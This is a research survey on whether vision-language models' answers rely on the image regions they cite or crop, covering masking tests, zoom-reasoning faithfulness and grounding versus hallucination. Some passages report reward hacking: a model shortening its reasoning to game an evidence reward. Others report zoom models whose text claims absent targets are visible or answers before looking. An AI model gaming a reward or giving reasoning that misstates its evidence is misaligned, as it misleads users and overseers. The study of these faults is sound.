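### Masking annotated and attended regions

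In *Look at Where You Think*, Wang, Wu and Wang (2026) applied both masks to 524 multiple-choice questions from V\* and TreeBench, two benchmarks about small details in large images. They masked the annotated evidence rather than regions that the model had cited. Qwen3.5-4B answered 37.0% of the questions correctly with the evidence masked and 59.2% with an equal area masked elsewhere. The control mask lowered accuracy by only about one point compared with the original images, so nearly all of the fall came from losing the evidence.

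The contrast was 38.7 points on V\*, where each question concerns a single small object, and 12.6 points on TreeBench, where questions relate several objects. The remaining 37.0% doesn't measure how often the model ignored the evidence, because some guesses on a multiple-choice test will be right. The model also wrote longer reasoning with the evidence masked, averaging 9,251 tokens compared with 5,784.

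For the sufficiency test, Wang and colleagues kept only the visual tokens inside the annotated box. Average accuracy was 60.7%, about the same as the 60.1% with all tokens, while keeping an equal area of other tokens gave 38.0%. On V\*, however, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.5%, so the surroundings sometimes helped. The test is easier to pass than one that crops the picture, because the vision encoder had already processed the whole image and the remaining tokens could carry information from outside the box.

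Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, added a module to Qwen3-VL-8B that retrieves image features for each step of the model's reasoning. They then masked the image regions that the module attended to most. Accuracy on V\* fell from 83.8% to 36.5%, but only to 77.7% when they masked the same number of regions at random.

The answers clearly depended on what those regions contained, but it is less clear that the attention weights reveal anything specific to this model. Masking the annotated box on V\* had a similar effect on Qwen3.5-4B, so using a separate detector to find and mask the right object might have caused almost the same drop.

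### Answers that stay the same

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, used regions located by a detector. They took questions from POPE, which asks whether an object is present in a photograph, and kept those where the answer is yes. Grounding DINO found the object and SAM 2 traced its outline. Lan and colleagues then blacked out either the outline or the whole box. In a separate test, an image editor replaced the object with an unrelated one. The table shows how often models still answered yes:

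| Model | Original (%) | Outline masked (%) | Box masked (%) | Object swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

These comparisons use the untouched image as the baseline, so they don't control for the effect of masking an equal area elsewhere. Even so, masking an object often left the answer unchanged. The swap is clearer evidence of failure, because the correct answer became no and the models still answered yes 27% to 63% of the time.

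The model's probabilities can change even when its answer doesn't, so Lan and colleagues also report the decision margin, $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$. If the probability of yes falls from 0.98 to 0.70, the answer stays the same but the margin drops from 3.9 to 0.8. In their tests, masking the object lowered the margin, but it usually stayed well above its level with no image.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the region instead of covering it. A program took the main noun phrase from each question, and a detector located it. If the detector found no confident match, the program blurred the whole image. Zhang then compared the model's probabilities for its next token before ($p_k$) and after ($p'_k$) the blur:

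$$\mathrm{VSI} = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{p'_k}$$

A score of zero means that the blur changed nothing. Across six models and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of questions scored below 0.05, which Zhang counts as insensitive. That threshold permits noticeable changes, since the score is 0.04 when the probability of yes falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and that of no rises from 0.10 to 0.20.

The models used the images. For Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the whole picture left only 6% of questions below the threshold, compared with about 42% when only a local region was blurred.

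Zhang argues that the encoder registers the local blur but the language model doesn't act on it. On 83 insensitive questions, a simple classifier using the encoder's output distinguished blurred from clean images with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the model's most likely next token changed for only 2% to 11% of the same questions. The classifier's success doesn't prove that the blur was strong enough, as Zhang takes it to, because the classifier only had to detect blur. A blurred dog may still be recognisable as a dog, in which case the model is right to keep its answer, and the unchanged answer doesn't show that it ignored the region.

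The six models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with a mean rank correlation of 0.40. This suggests that the questions explain part of the result, because some don't require a sharp view of the object. Insensitivity also doesn't reliably indicate error. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of questions wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, a set of questions about basic visual features, the relationship was reversed, with error rates of 15.0% for the least sensitive fifth and 25.0% for the most sensitive.

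### How masks mislead

A model can still answer correctly with the evidence masked if the answer is easy to guess. Most pairs of glasses have two arms, so a model may say "two" whatever the picture shows. Asking the question without an image helps detect such guessing. On POPE, most of the models Lan and colleagues tested fell to about 50% accuracy, or chance level, without an image. Guessing from the question therefore can't explain all the unchanged answers.

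Context is a more likely explanation. A photograph of a baseball player suggests a glove even when the glove is blacked out. A mask that follows an object's outline also preserves its shape, which may be why covering the whole bounding box lowered the rate of "yes" answers further. However, a larger mask also hides more of the surroundings, so the larger drop doesn't show that the model relied more on the object itself.

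Covering the cited region with a black rectangle can change the answer even if the answer didn't depend on that region, because such images are rare in training. Masking a different region as a control corrects for this only if both masks disturb the model equally. Replacing an object with realistic background looks more natural, but the edit may alter other parts of the picture.

Giving the model an "unknown" option is of limited use. With 75% of the image blacked out, the models tested by Lan and colleagues chose "unknown" at most 9% of the time. A tester should therefore expect a model that has lost its evidence to give a different answer, or even repeat its original one, instead of choosing "unknown".

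| Result | Most direct reading | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes under the evidence mask but not the control | The model needs something in the region | The evidence mask disturbs the image more |
| The answer survives the evidence mask | The model doesn't need the region | The mask leaves the evidence recognisable |
| The region alone gives the same answer | The region is sufficient for this model | The answer is easy to guess |
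| The answer follows the swapped content | The model can read the answer from the region | The edit changed other clues too |

### Attention maps and causal tracing

An attention map takes less computation than a masking test because it needs only a single run of the model. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that deeper layers attend to the right evidence even when the answer is wrong. They compared attention inside and outside human-annotated regions in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. A heat map could therefore highlight the right region and make a wrong answer look well supported.

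An attention map also depends on which word it is computed for. Wang and colleagues measured ten attention heads in Qwen3.5-4B that are good at locating evidence. When the model wrote a fact about an object during its reasoning, these heads gave the object about three times as much attention as an equal area of background. When it wrote the final answer, the object and background received about the same attention. A map computed only for the answer would therefore miss when the model read the image.

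Wang and colleagues then switched off the four best of these heads. Accuracy on a larger set of questions fell from 74.1% to 60.3%. Switching off four random heads from the same layers lowered it only to 73.5%. Unlike a map, this test shows that the heads affect the answers.

Causal tracing reverses the logic of masking: it damages the whole image, then restores one part of the model's internal computation to see whether the original result returns. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, first applied it to CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. They ran CLIP on a clean image, on a noisy version, and on the noisy version with one visual token's values at one layer copied from the clean run. The token's causal contribution is

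$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{patch}-s_{corr}}{s_{clean}-s_{corr}}$$

where $s_{clean}$, $s_{corr}$ and $s_{patch}$ are the matching scores from the three runs. If these are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.27, restoring the token recovers 70% of the lost score.

Influential tokens often didn't come from the object named in the text. Across 100 samples, the correlation between a token's contribution and its image patch's overlap (IoU) with the object's box was 0.062. In six larger vision-language models, the correlation was between −0.02 and 0.09.

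IoU is a poor measure for this purpose because a patch is usually much smaller than an object, so it scores low even when it lies entirely inside the box. Kumar S and colleagues report an influential token with an IoU of 0.049, which could be completely inside the box. Other influential tokens had no overlap with the box, so the measure probably doesn't explain the whole mismatch, but the study is small and preliminary.

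Causal tracing also helps show where in the network the evidence is stored. A vision encoder mixes information between patches, so a token from outside the box may carry information about the object inside it. Deleting only the tokens inside the box could leave some of this evidence behind. Covering the box's pixels before encoding avoids this problem.

### Testing written explanations

Some models explain an answer in words instead of citing a region. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes an object from an image and checks whether the object appears in the explanation. The effect of the removal is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answer probabilities. If three options go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the effect is 0.3. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across questions, between this effect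 and whether the object appears in the explanation.

The test covered eight open models and 5,307 pairs of images. An AI model chose a small object to remove from each image, without being told to pick the evidence for the answer. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that also require general knowledge, the average correlation was 0.303 when models answered first and explained afterwards, and 0.200 when they reasoned first. On SNLI-VE, which tests whether an image supports a sentence, the corresponding averages were 0.264 and 0.129.

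The explanations written after the answer followed the effects more closely, even though they can't have influenced the answer. The score measures whether the text names objects that mattered, not whether the text itself shaped the answer. All four correlations are weak.

A simpler score counts a failure only when removing an object changes the top answer and the explanation doesn't mention that object. Every model scored at least 0.858, but this score can be high just because few removals change the answer. If only 10% do, a model that never mentions the object still scores 0.90.

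The study also measured the side effects of editing by instructing the editor to preserve everything in 500 SNLI-VE images. When Qwen3.5-9B answered before reasoning, its top answer still changed 3.6% of the time, compared with 9.4% when the editor removed an object. When it reasoned first, the figures were 8.0% and 13.8%. Without this control, a tester would wrongly attribute all of the changes to the missing object.

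The same calculation could test answers that cite image regions. A program would check whether the model had cited the region containing the removed object, rather than whether the explanation mentions the object.

### The contrast as a training reward

*Evidence-RL* (2026) uses a similar contrast to reward correct answers that depend on the relevant part of the image. For an answer $y$ to a question $q$, it measures the fall in log-probability when a program masks region $\Omega$:

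$$s(\Omega)=\log p(y\mid I,q)-\log p(y\mid I_{\setminus\Omega},q)$$

The evidence regions are object boxes from COCO, a standard set of annotated photographs, and not regions that the model cites. The program compares each with several control regions of the same area:

$$m=\tanh\left(\frac{s(\Omega_{ev})-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the controls' scores, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The tanh function keeps $m$ between −1 and 1. If $R_{ans}$ is the score for a correct answer, the reward is

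$$R=R_{ans}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\right)+0.1\,m$$

Suppose three control masks lower the log-probability of a correct answer by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean drop is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.33. If the evidence mask lowers it by 0.6, $m$ is 0.30 and the reward is 0.98. If the evidence mask lowers it by 0.4, $m$ is −0.30 and the reward is 0.02. Almost the whole reward for a correct answer can therefore depend on whether the evidence mask's drop is slightly above or slightly below the control mean. A wrong answer can receive at most 0.1.

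This training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over nine benchmarks from 61.19 to 67.13. The gain was 11.34 points for Qwen3.5-9B but only 1.33 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The most direct test of the reward compared the trained Qwen3.5-9B with a version that had the same training data and computing budget but was rewarded only for correct answers. The version trained with the evidence reward scored 12.58 points higher on average.

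Most of that lead comes from improvement under the evidence reward, since rewarding only correctness left the average just 1.24 points below the starting model. However, a large share comes from one benchmark, MMMU, a set of college-level questions. Rewarding only correctness lowered the MMMU score from 66.21 to 36.00, while the evidence reward raised it to 75.67. Without MMMU, the average lead is 9.2 points.

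The reward depends more on which region is masked than on how it is masked. Masking a random object's box instead of the relevant object's cut the average $m$ from 0.268 to 0.015. *Evidence-RL* replaces the region's visual tokens with the mean of neighbouring tokens, which separated evidence from controls slightly better than zeros or random noise did. Because it masks tokens after the encoder, other tokens may still contain some information about the region.

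Models can also exploit the reward. In a variant that averaged $m$ over every reasoning token, the model raised its reward by cutting words with little connection to the image. Its reasoning on counting questions shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens, and its average benchmark score was slightly lower than with the standard reward.

Other methods use masked images as training examples. *DeFacto* (2025) teaches the model to answer "Unknown" when the evidence is hidden. It also includes images with irrelevant regions masked, so that the model doesn't learn to answer "Unknown" whenever it sees a mask. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) first selects answers that become much less likely when the image is blank, to avoid training on questions the model can answer without the image. It then removes the patches that most affect those answers.

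### Regions the model cites itself

The masking experiments above all covered regions chosen using annotations, attention weights, detectors or object labels, not regions the model itself cited. Their results show what the answers depended on, but not whether the model would have cited those regions. To test that, a builder has to cover the regions the system cites in its own output.

If reference regions are available, masking the cited region and the reference region separately can reveal a citation that points to the wrong place. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.88 under the control, 0.86 with the cited region masked and 0.12 with the reference region masked. The model needed the reference region but cited something else. Measuring only the fall in accuracy from masking the reference region would have made this model look faithful.

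*EVADE* (2026) crops the region the model itself cited instead of covering it. The model answers from the full image, then again from an enlarged crop. The system accepts the answer if the two match and the higher of their confidence scores passes a threshold. This is a stronger check than asking twice about the same image, which tends to reproduce the same mistake. It tests whether the crop is enough for the model to repeat its answer, so a guess that ignores both images could still pass.

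The evidence mask can also help a system decide when to withhold an answer. Varun Kotte's *EVICT*, on the programme of the 2026 *GRAIL-V* workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR, applies "counterfactual dropout" to question answering where the system may decline to answer. The simplest rule of this kind is to mask the cited region, ask the question again, and withhold the answer if it stays the same.

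That rule can reject good answers about charts. Suppose someone asks whether a ferry carried more passengers in 2023 than in 2021, and the model correctly answers yes and cites both bars. If a white mask covers both bars, the model may still answer yes because the other bars show traffic rising every year. If the mask covers only the short 2021 bar, the model may read the blank space as zero passengers and again answer yes. The rule would withhold a correct answer in both cases, even if the model had originally read the bars.

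The rule can also accept a wrong answer. If the model misreads the 2023 label as 470,000, masking the label may well change the answer. That would show that the model relied on the label, but not that it read the label correctly. Changing a value in a chart is usually more informative than hiding it. If the tester redraws the 2023 bar and its label at 350,000, a model that reads either one should change its answer to match.

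## Checking the crops a model takes while it reasons

Some models can zoom in on part of an image before they answer. For example, a model asked for the number on a distant ferry's hull may write that the lettering is too small to read, request an enlarged crop of the hull, and then answer 47. The model still has the full image and may have arrived at 47 before it received the crop, so a reader can't assume that the crop was the evidence for the answer.

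### The zoom loop and its reward

In *DeepEyes*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons. At each turn, the model writes its reasoning and then either answers or gives the coordinates of a box. A program crops that box from the original image and appends the crop to the model's input, which still contains the full image and the earlier text. The model then continues and can zoom again.

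The training needs only questions and correct answers. For a whole response $\tau$, the reward is

$$R(\tau) = R_{acc}(\tau) + R_{format}(\tau) + \mathbf{1}[R_{acc}(\tau) > 0]\; R_{tool}(\tau)$$

where $R_{acc}$ rewards a correct answer and $R_{format}$ depends on whether the output is well formed. $R_{tool}$ is a bonus for zooming at least once, which the model gets only if its answer is correct. Accuracy on V\* rose from 71.2% to 90.1%. However, nothing in the reward depends on what the crop shows. A response that zooms in on empty sea and then answers 47 earns as much as one that zooms in on the hull.

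*Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model of the same name with a bonus for zooming in that shrinks as zooming becomes more common. Before weighting, each response that zooms earns $\max(H - r, 0)$, where $r$ is the share of responses to that question that zoom and $H$ is the target share. With a target of 0.3, the bonus is 0.2 when one response in ten zooms and zero once three in ten do. Without a bonus, the model stopped zooming, because its early attempts often failed and many training questions didn't need a crop. Su and colleagues had also seen GPT-4o zoom in on the wrong place, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so they didn't simply copy its responses as training examples.

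*CodeV* (2025) describes a model whose reward does depend on the crop. It rewards relevant crops and penalises large, uninformative ones.

### Changing the crop or changing the text

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested whether DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner need their crops. In one test, they kept the written reasoning and replaced the crop with one from a shifted and rescaled box that barely overlapped the original. In the other, they kept the crop and had GPT-4o insert one mistake into the reasoning. In both tests, the model then gave its final answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on V\* and on HR-Bench, a set of questions about very large images.

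| Model | Benchmark | Wrong crop | Error in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V\* | −1.05 | −13.09 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | −0.75 | −13.25 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | +0.12 | −9.00 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V\* | −1.64 | −8.20 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | −0.14 | −4.51 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | −0.55 | −3.16 |

All six changes from text errors are statistically significant, while no change from a wrong crop is. Replacing the crop with random noise, or masking the annotated target inside it, also changed accuracy on V\* by about a point or less.

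Inserting a mistake is a more severe test than misplacing a crop, because the mistake has to favour one of the wrong answer options, while a misplaced crop usually just shows something else. The wrong crop may also come too late to matter. If the retained text already gives the hull number as 47, the model can copy it from there. A small effect from the wrong crop therefore shows that the answer didn't need the crop once the text existed, but the model may still have used the crop to write that text.

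Net accuracy can also understate how many answers change. If a wrong crop makes five correct answers in a hundred wrong and corrects four others, accuracy falls by only one point. Liu and colleagues therefore also counted answers that changed in either direction, and text errors still had the larger effect for both models.

### Whether the crop would support the answer

A crop can be good evidence even if the model ignored it, so Liu and colleagues scored the crops separately, with GPT-4o as the judge. A crop is relevant if it supports the model's answer. The crops are sufficient if GPT-4o can reach the correct answer from them alone.

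DeepEyes answered 89.0% of the V\* questions correctly, but its crops were sufficient for only 59.4% and relevant for 50.0%. Pixel-Reasoner answered 87.4% correctly, and its crops were sufficient for 41.0% and relevant for 26.2%. Human annotators rated sufficiency at 56.5% for DeepEyes and 43.7% for Pixel-Reasoner, close to the judge's figures. DeepEyes takes very small crops, averaging 0.7% of the image on V\*, which may explain why only 10.5% were relevant on questions about the relative position of two objects.

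To improve the crops, Liu and colleagues replaced the zoom bonus with a reward for crops that are sufficient and small:

$$r = r_{acc} + r_{format} + \alpha\, r_s\, r_m, \qquad r_m = \frac{\bar{n}}{n}$$

The term $r_s$ is 1 if a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer correctly from the response's crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The number of visual tokens in those crops is $n$, and $\bar{n}$ is the average over all responses to the same question. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.5, and $r_m$ is capped at 2. Suppose three responses use 200, 400 and 600 tokens. If all their crops are sufficient, the extra rewards are 1.00, 0.50 and 0.33. If the crops in the 200-token response miss the hull number, that response's extra reward is 0.

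They compared four rewards, starting each time from the same model and using the same questions. These are the results on V\*:

| Reward | Relevant (%) | Sufficient (%) | Total crop area, as a share of the image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and format | 20.0 | 28.8 | 15 |
| The same, with Pixel-Reasoner's bonus | 3.7 | 7.9 | 8 |
| The same, with sufficient and small crops | 61.3 | 75.9 | 4 |
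| The same, with sufficient crops of any size | 25.7 | 58.1 | 199 |

Without the size term, the model simply requested the whole image twice.

The new reward made the crops much better evidence, but the model's answers still depended only slightly on them. A wrong crop lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on V\*, 0.6 on HR-Bench 4K and 1.7 on HR-Bench 8K, while an error in the text lowered it by about 17 points on each benchmark.

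### What models write after receiving a crop

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, avoided the problem of retained text. On V\*, they stopped each model at its first zoom and returned a crop of their choosing, either centred on the target or taken at random from an area without it. The model then wrote its next turn, and a judge model decided whether the new text claimed the target was visible.

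| Model | Denies a target that is there (%) | Claims a target that isn't there (%) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 | 50.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 | 70.8 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 | 55.2 |
| FaithTwI | 8.7 | 2.2 | 94.5 |

Zhao and colleagues trained FaithTwI. DeepEyes scored 50%, the same as a model that always answers yes, because it reported the target as present almost every time. It also reported the target in 98.0% of plain black images, and Pixel-Reasoner did so in 95.1%. Four annotators who didn't know which model they were judging labelled 672 samples, and the judge agreed with them on 95.6% of the replaced crops.

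The full image remains in the input and contains the target, so some of these claims may describe the full image instead of the crop. Even then, a reader would get no warning that the crop shows the wrong place.

CodeV makes the opposite mistake, reporting that the target is absent from most crops that contain it. It usually zooms again when a crop misses the target, but because it also rejects most correct crops, the repeated zooming doesn't show that it is using the crop's contents.

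DeepEyes often answered before it cropped the image. Asked about the colour of a cart, it wrote that the cart was green, chose that option, and only then zoomed in. On V\*, it answered before the first crop on 88.0% of questions, and its final answer was the same in 95.2% of those cases, or 83.7% of all questions. Early answering can't explain the other two models' errors, because Pixel-Reasoner answered before the crop on only 21.8% of questions and CodeV on 8.2%.

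Zhao and colleagues call a model faithful if its text agrees with the crop. A faithful model may not rely on the crop, because it could describe the crop accurately and still take its answer from the full image. Anyone who runs the zoom tool can test for both faithfulness and reliance, even with a hosted model, by returning a different crop and checking whether the model's text and final answer change to match.

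### Questions that don't need a crop

Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that many training questions can be answered from the full image. On such a question, the model gets the same reward whether or not it uses the crop. As training improves the model's answers from the full image, fewer questions need a crop.

To look for this pattern, they repeated the DeepEyes training and tested the model every ten steps. Over 80 steps, its accuracy on V\* without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. Meanwhile, the rate at which it claimed an absent target was present rose from 51.7% to 100%, and the rate at which it denied a visible one fell from 24.6% to zero. At the end, zooming raised accuracy by only 2.2 points on V\* and lowered it by 2.0 points on HR-Bench 4K.

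The released models gained little from zooming either. In the same study, DeepEyes scored 81.8% on V\* with the zoom tool and 83.8% without it, while the tool raised Pixel-Reasoner's score by 2.6 points and CodeV's by 2.9. Zhao and colleagues write that all three models zoom on more than 94% of questions, but in their detailed results Pixel-Reasoner zooms on 41% to 76%.

These trends fit the explanation but don't establish it, since the zoom bonus was also in force throughout the training.

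Their remedy is to keep choosing questions for which a correct crop helps the current model. If $V^+$ is a correct crop for question $q$ about image $I$, and $\pi_t$ is the model at training step $t$, they keep the question when

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\pi_t}(I, V^+, q) - \mathrm{acc}_{\pi_t}(I, q) \ge \delta$$

Suppose the threshold $\delta$ is 0.25, and the model answers correctly in two of eight attempts from the full image and seven of eight with the crop added. The gain is 0.625, so the question stays. Later in training, the model may succeed in six of eight attempts from the full image and still seven of eight with the crop. The gain is then 0.125, so the question is dropped. The model receives the correct crop only during this check and has to find the region itself in training.

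To get enough suitable questions, Zhao and colleagues used SAM 3 to find objects of at most 64 by 64 pixels in large images and had a language model write 13,000 questions about them. They hid the evidence for 7.5% of these questions, so the right response to those is that the question can't be answered. Of the questions checked during training, 22.6% passed the selection rule.

They also added a reward for answering correctly without zooming when the model can do so reliably. Otherwise, a model that always zooms might get worse at answering directly, and the rule would then overestimate how many questions need a crop.

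FaithTwI recognised whether the target was present in 94.5% of the controlled crops. It scored 90.1% on V\*, up from 78.5% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K, up from 67.9%. Without the zoom tool, the trained model scored 71.5% on HR-Bench 8K, so zooming added 5.8 points after training. Zheng and colleagues report the same V\* score for DeepEyes, so accuracy alone wouldn't show how differently the two models treat a wrong crop.

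### The reward or the questions

Liu and colleagues attribute useless crops to a reward that the model receives for any crop, while Zhao and colleagues attribute them to questions that can be answered without cropping. Both could be right, because a useless crop is least likely to hurt the model's answer when the model can answer without one.

The reward strongly affects where a model zooms. Across the four rewards compared, sufficiency on V\* ranged from 7.9% to 75.9% with the questions unchanged. The zoom bonus can't be the only cause of poor crops, because they were also poor when the reward covered only the answer and format. Rewarding relevant crops also doesn't guarantee that a model will use them, as CodeV's denials show.

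Liu and colleagues also kept their own reward and replaced the DeepEyes questions with Pixel-Reasoner's. Sufficiency on V\* fell only slightly, from 75.9% to 75.1%. This doesn't rule out the other explanation, because neither set of questions was updated as the model learned to answer without zooming.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the question-based explanation comes from FaithTwI itself. Without question selection and the reward for direct answers, recognition fell only from 94.5% to 91.9%. It fell much further, to 51.9%, without the 1,000 worked examples on which Zhao and colleagues had trained the model before reinforcement learning. This version still trained on the selected questions, but it claimed to see the target in 96.3% of crops that lacked it.

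In the worked examples, the text after each crop describes what the crop shows and states whether the target is fully, partly or not visible. This teaches the tested skill directly, which probably accounts for most of the high recognition score. Selection may matter more for making the zoom useful. Accuracy on HR-Bench 8K was 77.3% with both selection and the direct-answer reward, and 71.9% with neither.

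Still, the effect of worked examples doesn't always last through reinforcement learning. Pixel-Reasoner's examples included wrong crops followed by a correction, but after reinforcement learning the model still claimed to see absent targets more than half the time. The version of FaithTwI that scored 91.9% had also trained on questions about tiny objects, so that comparison didn't fully remove the effect of question choice. A cleaner experiment would train the same starting model with and without a zoom bonus, on questions that need a crop and on questions that don't, and then swap the crops.

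### Larger models and other kinds of visual step

All the crop swaps above used models with about 7 billion parameters. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B on 1,200 questions, after removing those that a model could usually answer from a written description of the image. The models could ask for highlights, lines and labels as well as crops. A separate image editor carried out each request and returned the new image.

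In the corrupted condition, the editor altered evidence that mattered to the question while keeping the image natural. The models weren't told. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the two categories of questions about 3D scenes averaged:

| Model | Text reasoning only | Edited images | Corrupted images | 3D scenes, edited | 3D scenes, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
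| o3 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 39.3 | 67.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 56.2 | 53.9 | 77.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 57.0 | 40.0 |

The drops are small overall but average 13.6 points on 3D scenes, so these models don't simply ignore the images they get back. Their answers also changed on 32.7% to 54.2% of questions, although some of these changes would probably occur between two ordinary runs. Although the models relied on the images, three of the four did better with text reasoning alone, and o3 gained only 0.3 points from the edited images.

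This doesn't show that larger models are free of the fault in DeepEyes. A corrupted image can suggest a wrong answer, whereas a misplaced crop often suggests no answer at all, and the models in *See2Think* generated their later reasoning anew. The ordinary edits were often faulty too, which probably narrows the gap between the two conditions. A judge gave them an average score of 0.59 to 0.63 out of 1 for carrying out the request correctly.

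Written reasoning can misdescribe an image even when the model has no zoom tool. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet to separate descriptive statements from inferences and check each descriptive statement against the image. They found that some correct answers followed false descriptions and some wrong answers followed accurate ones. On MMVP, 8.4% of the descriptive statements from ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, were false.

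When Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged false statements for ThinkLite-VL to rewrite, the rate fell to 1.7% and answer accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. The checker and the judge come from the same family, so some of the improvement may reflect shared judgements. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the checker, the rate fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%.

Uppaal and colleagues didn't test whether the answers relied on these statements.

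## Whether grounding reduces hallucination

The statement that grounding reduces hallucination can mean any of four things:

- Training a model on grounding tasks makes it hallucinate less, even when it returns no regions.
- Writing regions alongside the text makes a model hallucinate less.
- Checking each statement against a region afterwards removes false ones.
- The quality of the cited region shows when a system should withhold its answer.

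Accurate grounding and reduced hallucination each need their own evidence. A model might learn to draw accurate boxes and still describe things that aren't in the image. A separate check could also remove false objects from the captions of a model that has never drawn a box.

### CHAIR and POPE

Most of the evidence comes from two measures, CHAIR and POPE. Both use photographs with annotated objects, usually from COCO. CHAIR counts false objects in captions, either as a share of all mentioned objects or as a share of captions:

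$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are absent}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

POPE consists of questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects come from three sets: random objects, common objects, and objects that often appear with those in the image. The last set, known as adversarial, is usually the hardest. The main score is accuracy.

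Suppose a photograph shows a boat, a person, a bench and a bird. One model writes "a person and a dog sit on a bench in a boat". Of the four objects in this caption, only the dog is absent from the photograph, so $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is 25%. Asked whether the photograph shows a boat, a bird, a dog and a car, the same model answers all four questions correctly, for a POPE accuracy of 100%. Another model writes only "a boat", for a $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ of zero, but answers yes to all four questions, for a POPE accuracy of 50%.

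CHAIR and POPE can disagree because CHAIR checks only the objects a model mentions, while POPE checks only the objects named in its questions. A model can also improve its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends reading both measures alongside coverage, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions.

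Longer captions are also more likely to contain a false mention, because they name more objects. If each mention has a 10% chance of being false, 19% of captions that name two objects will contain a false one, compared with 52% of captions that name seven. $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ corrects for this, but *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) still found more hallucination in longer captions, so comparisons need captions of similar length.

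### Training on grounding tasks

Matching phrases to regions requires more detailed image analysis than captioning the whole image, so it might make a model less likely to name things it can't locate. Work on Shikra and Ferret, two 2023 models that link text to regions, suggested that it does, though the evidence came mainly from yes-or-no questions about objects.

Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) raise two objections to that evidence in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* Nobody had shown that answers to such questions predict what a model writes in a free-form caption. The tests also probably underestimated hallucination because they used COCO images, which are part of most models' training data.

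They therefore tested captions as well as questions, and added images from Objects365, which has 365 object classes to COCO's 80. CHAIR's list of synonyms doesn't cover the extra classes, so they matched each noun phrase to a class by embedding similarity. They also used FaithScore, in which a language model splits a caption into separate facts and a question-answering model checks each fact against the image.

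The experiment used three language models: Llama-3 8B, Phi-3-mini and Vicuna 7B. Each learned from the same 400,000 short captions, 23,000 long captions and 170,000 yes-or-no questions. Some versions also received 640,000 examples of finding or describing a region, the 150,000 grounded captions of Flickr30k Entities, or both. The table shows $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ for short captions on Objects365, in per cent:

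| Language model | No grounding data | Grounded captions | Region examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 14.51 | 13.33 | 12.74 | 12.48 |
| Phi-3 | 12.99 | 13.17 | 13.30 | 12.27 |
| Vicuna | 12.44 | 12.62 | 12.85 | 12.60 |
| Vicuna, different image adapter | 15.82 | 14.42 | 15.81 | 16.68 |

Geigle and colleagues conclude that grounding data has little or no effect on hallucination. Llama-3 is a possible exception. With both kinds of grounding data, its hallucination rate also fell for long captions, from 30.8% to 26.4%, while coverage hardly changed. But its FaithScore on short captions fell slightly, and the last row of the table shows a change in the opposite direction, so the lower hallucination rate may be due to chance variation between training runs.

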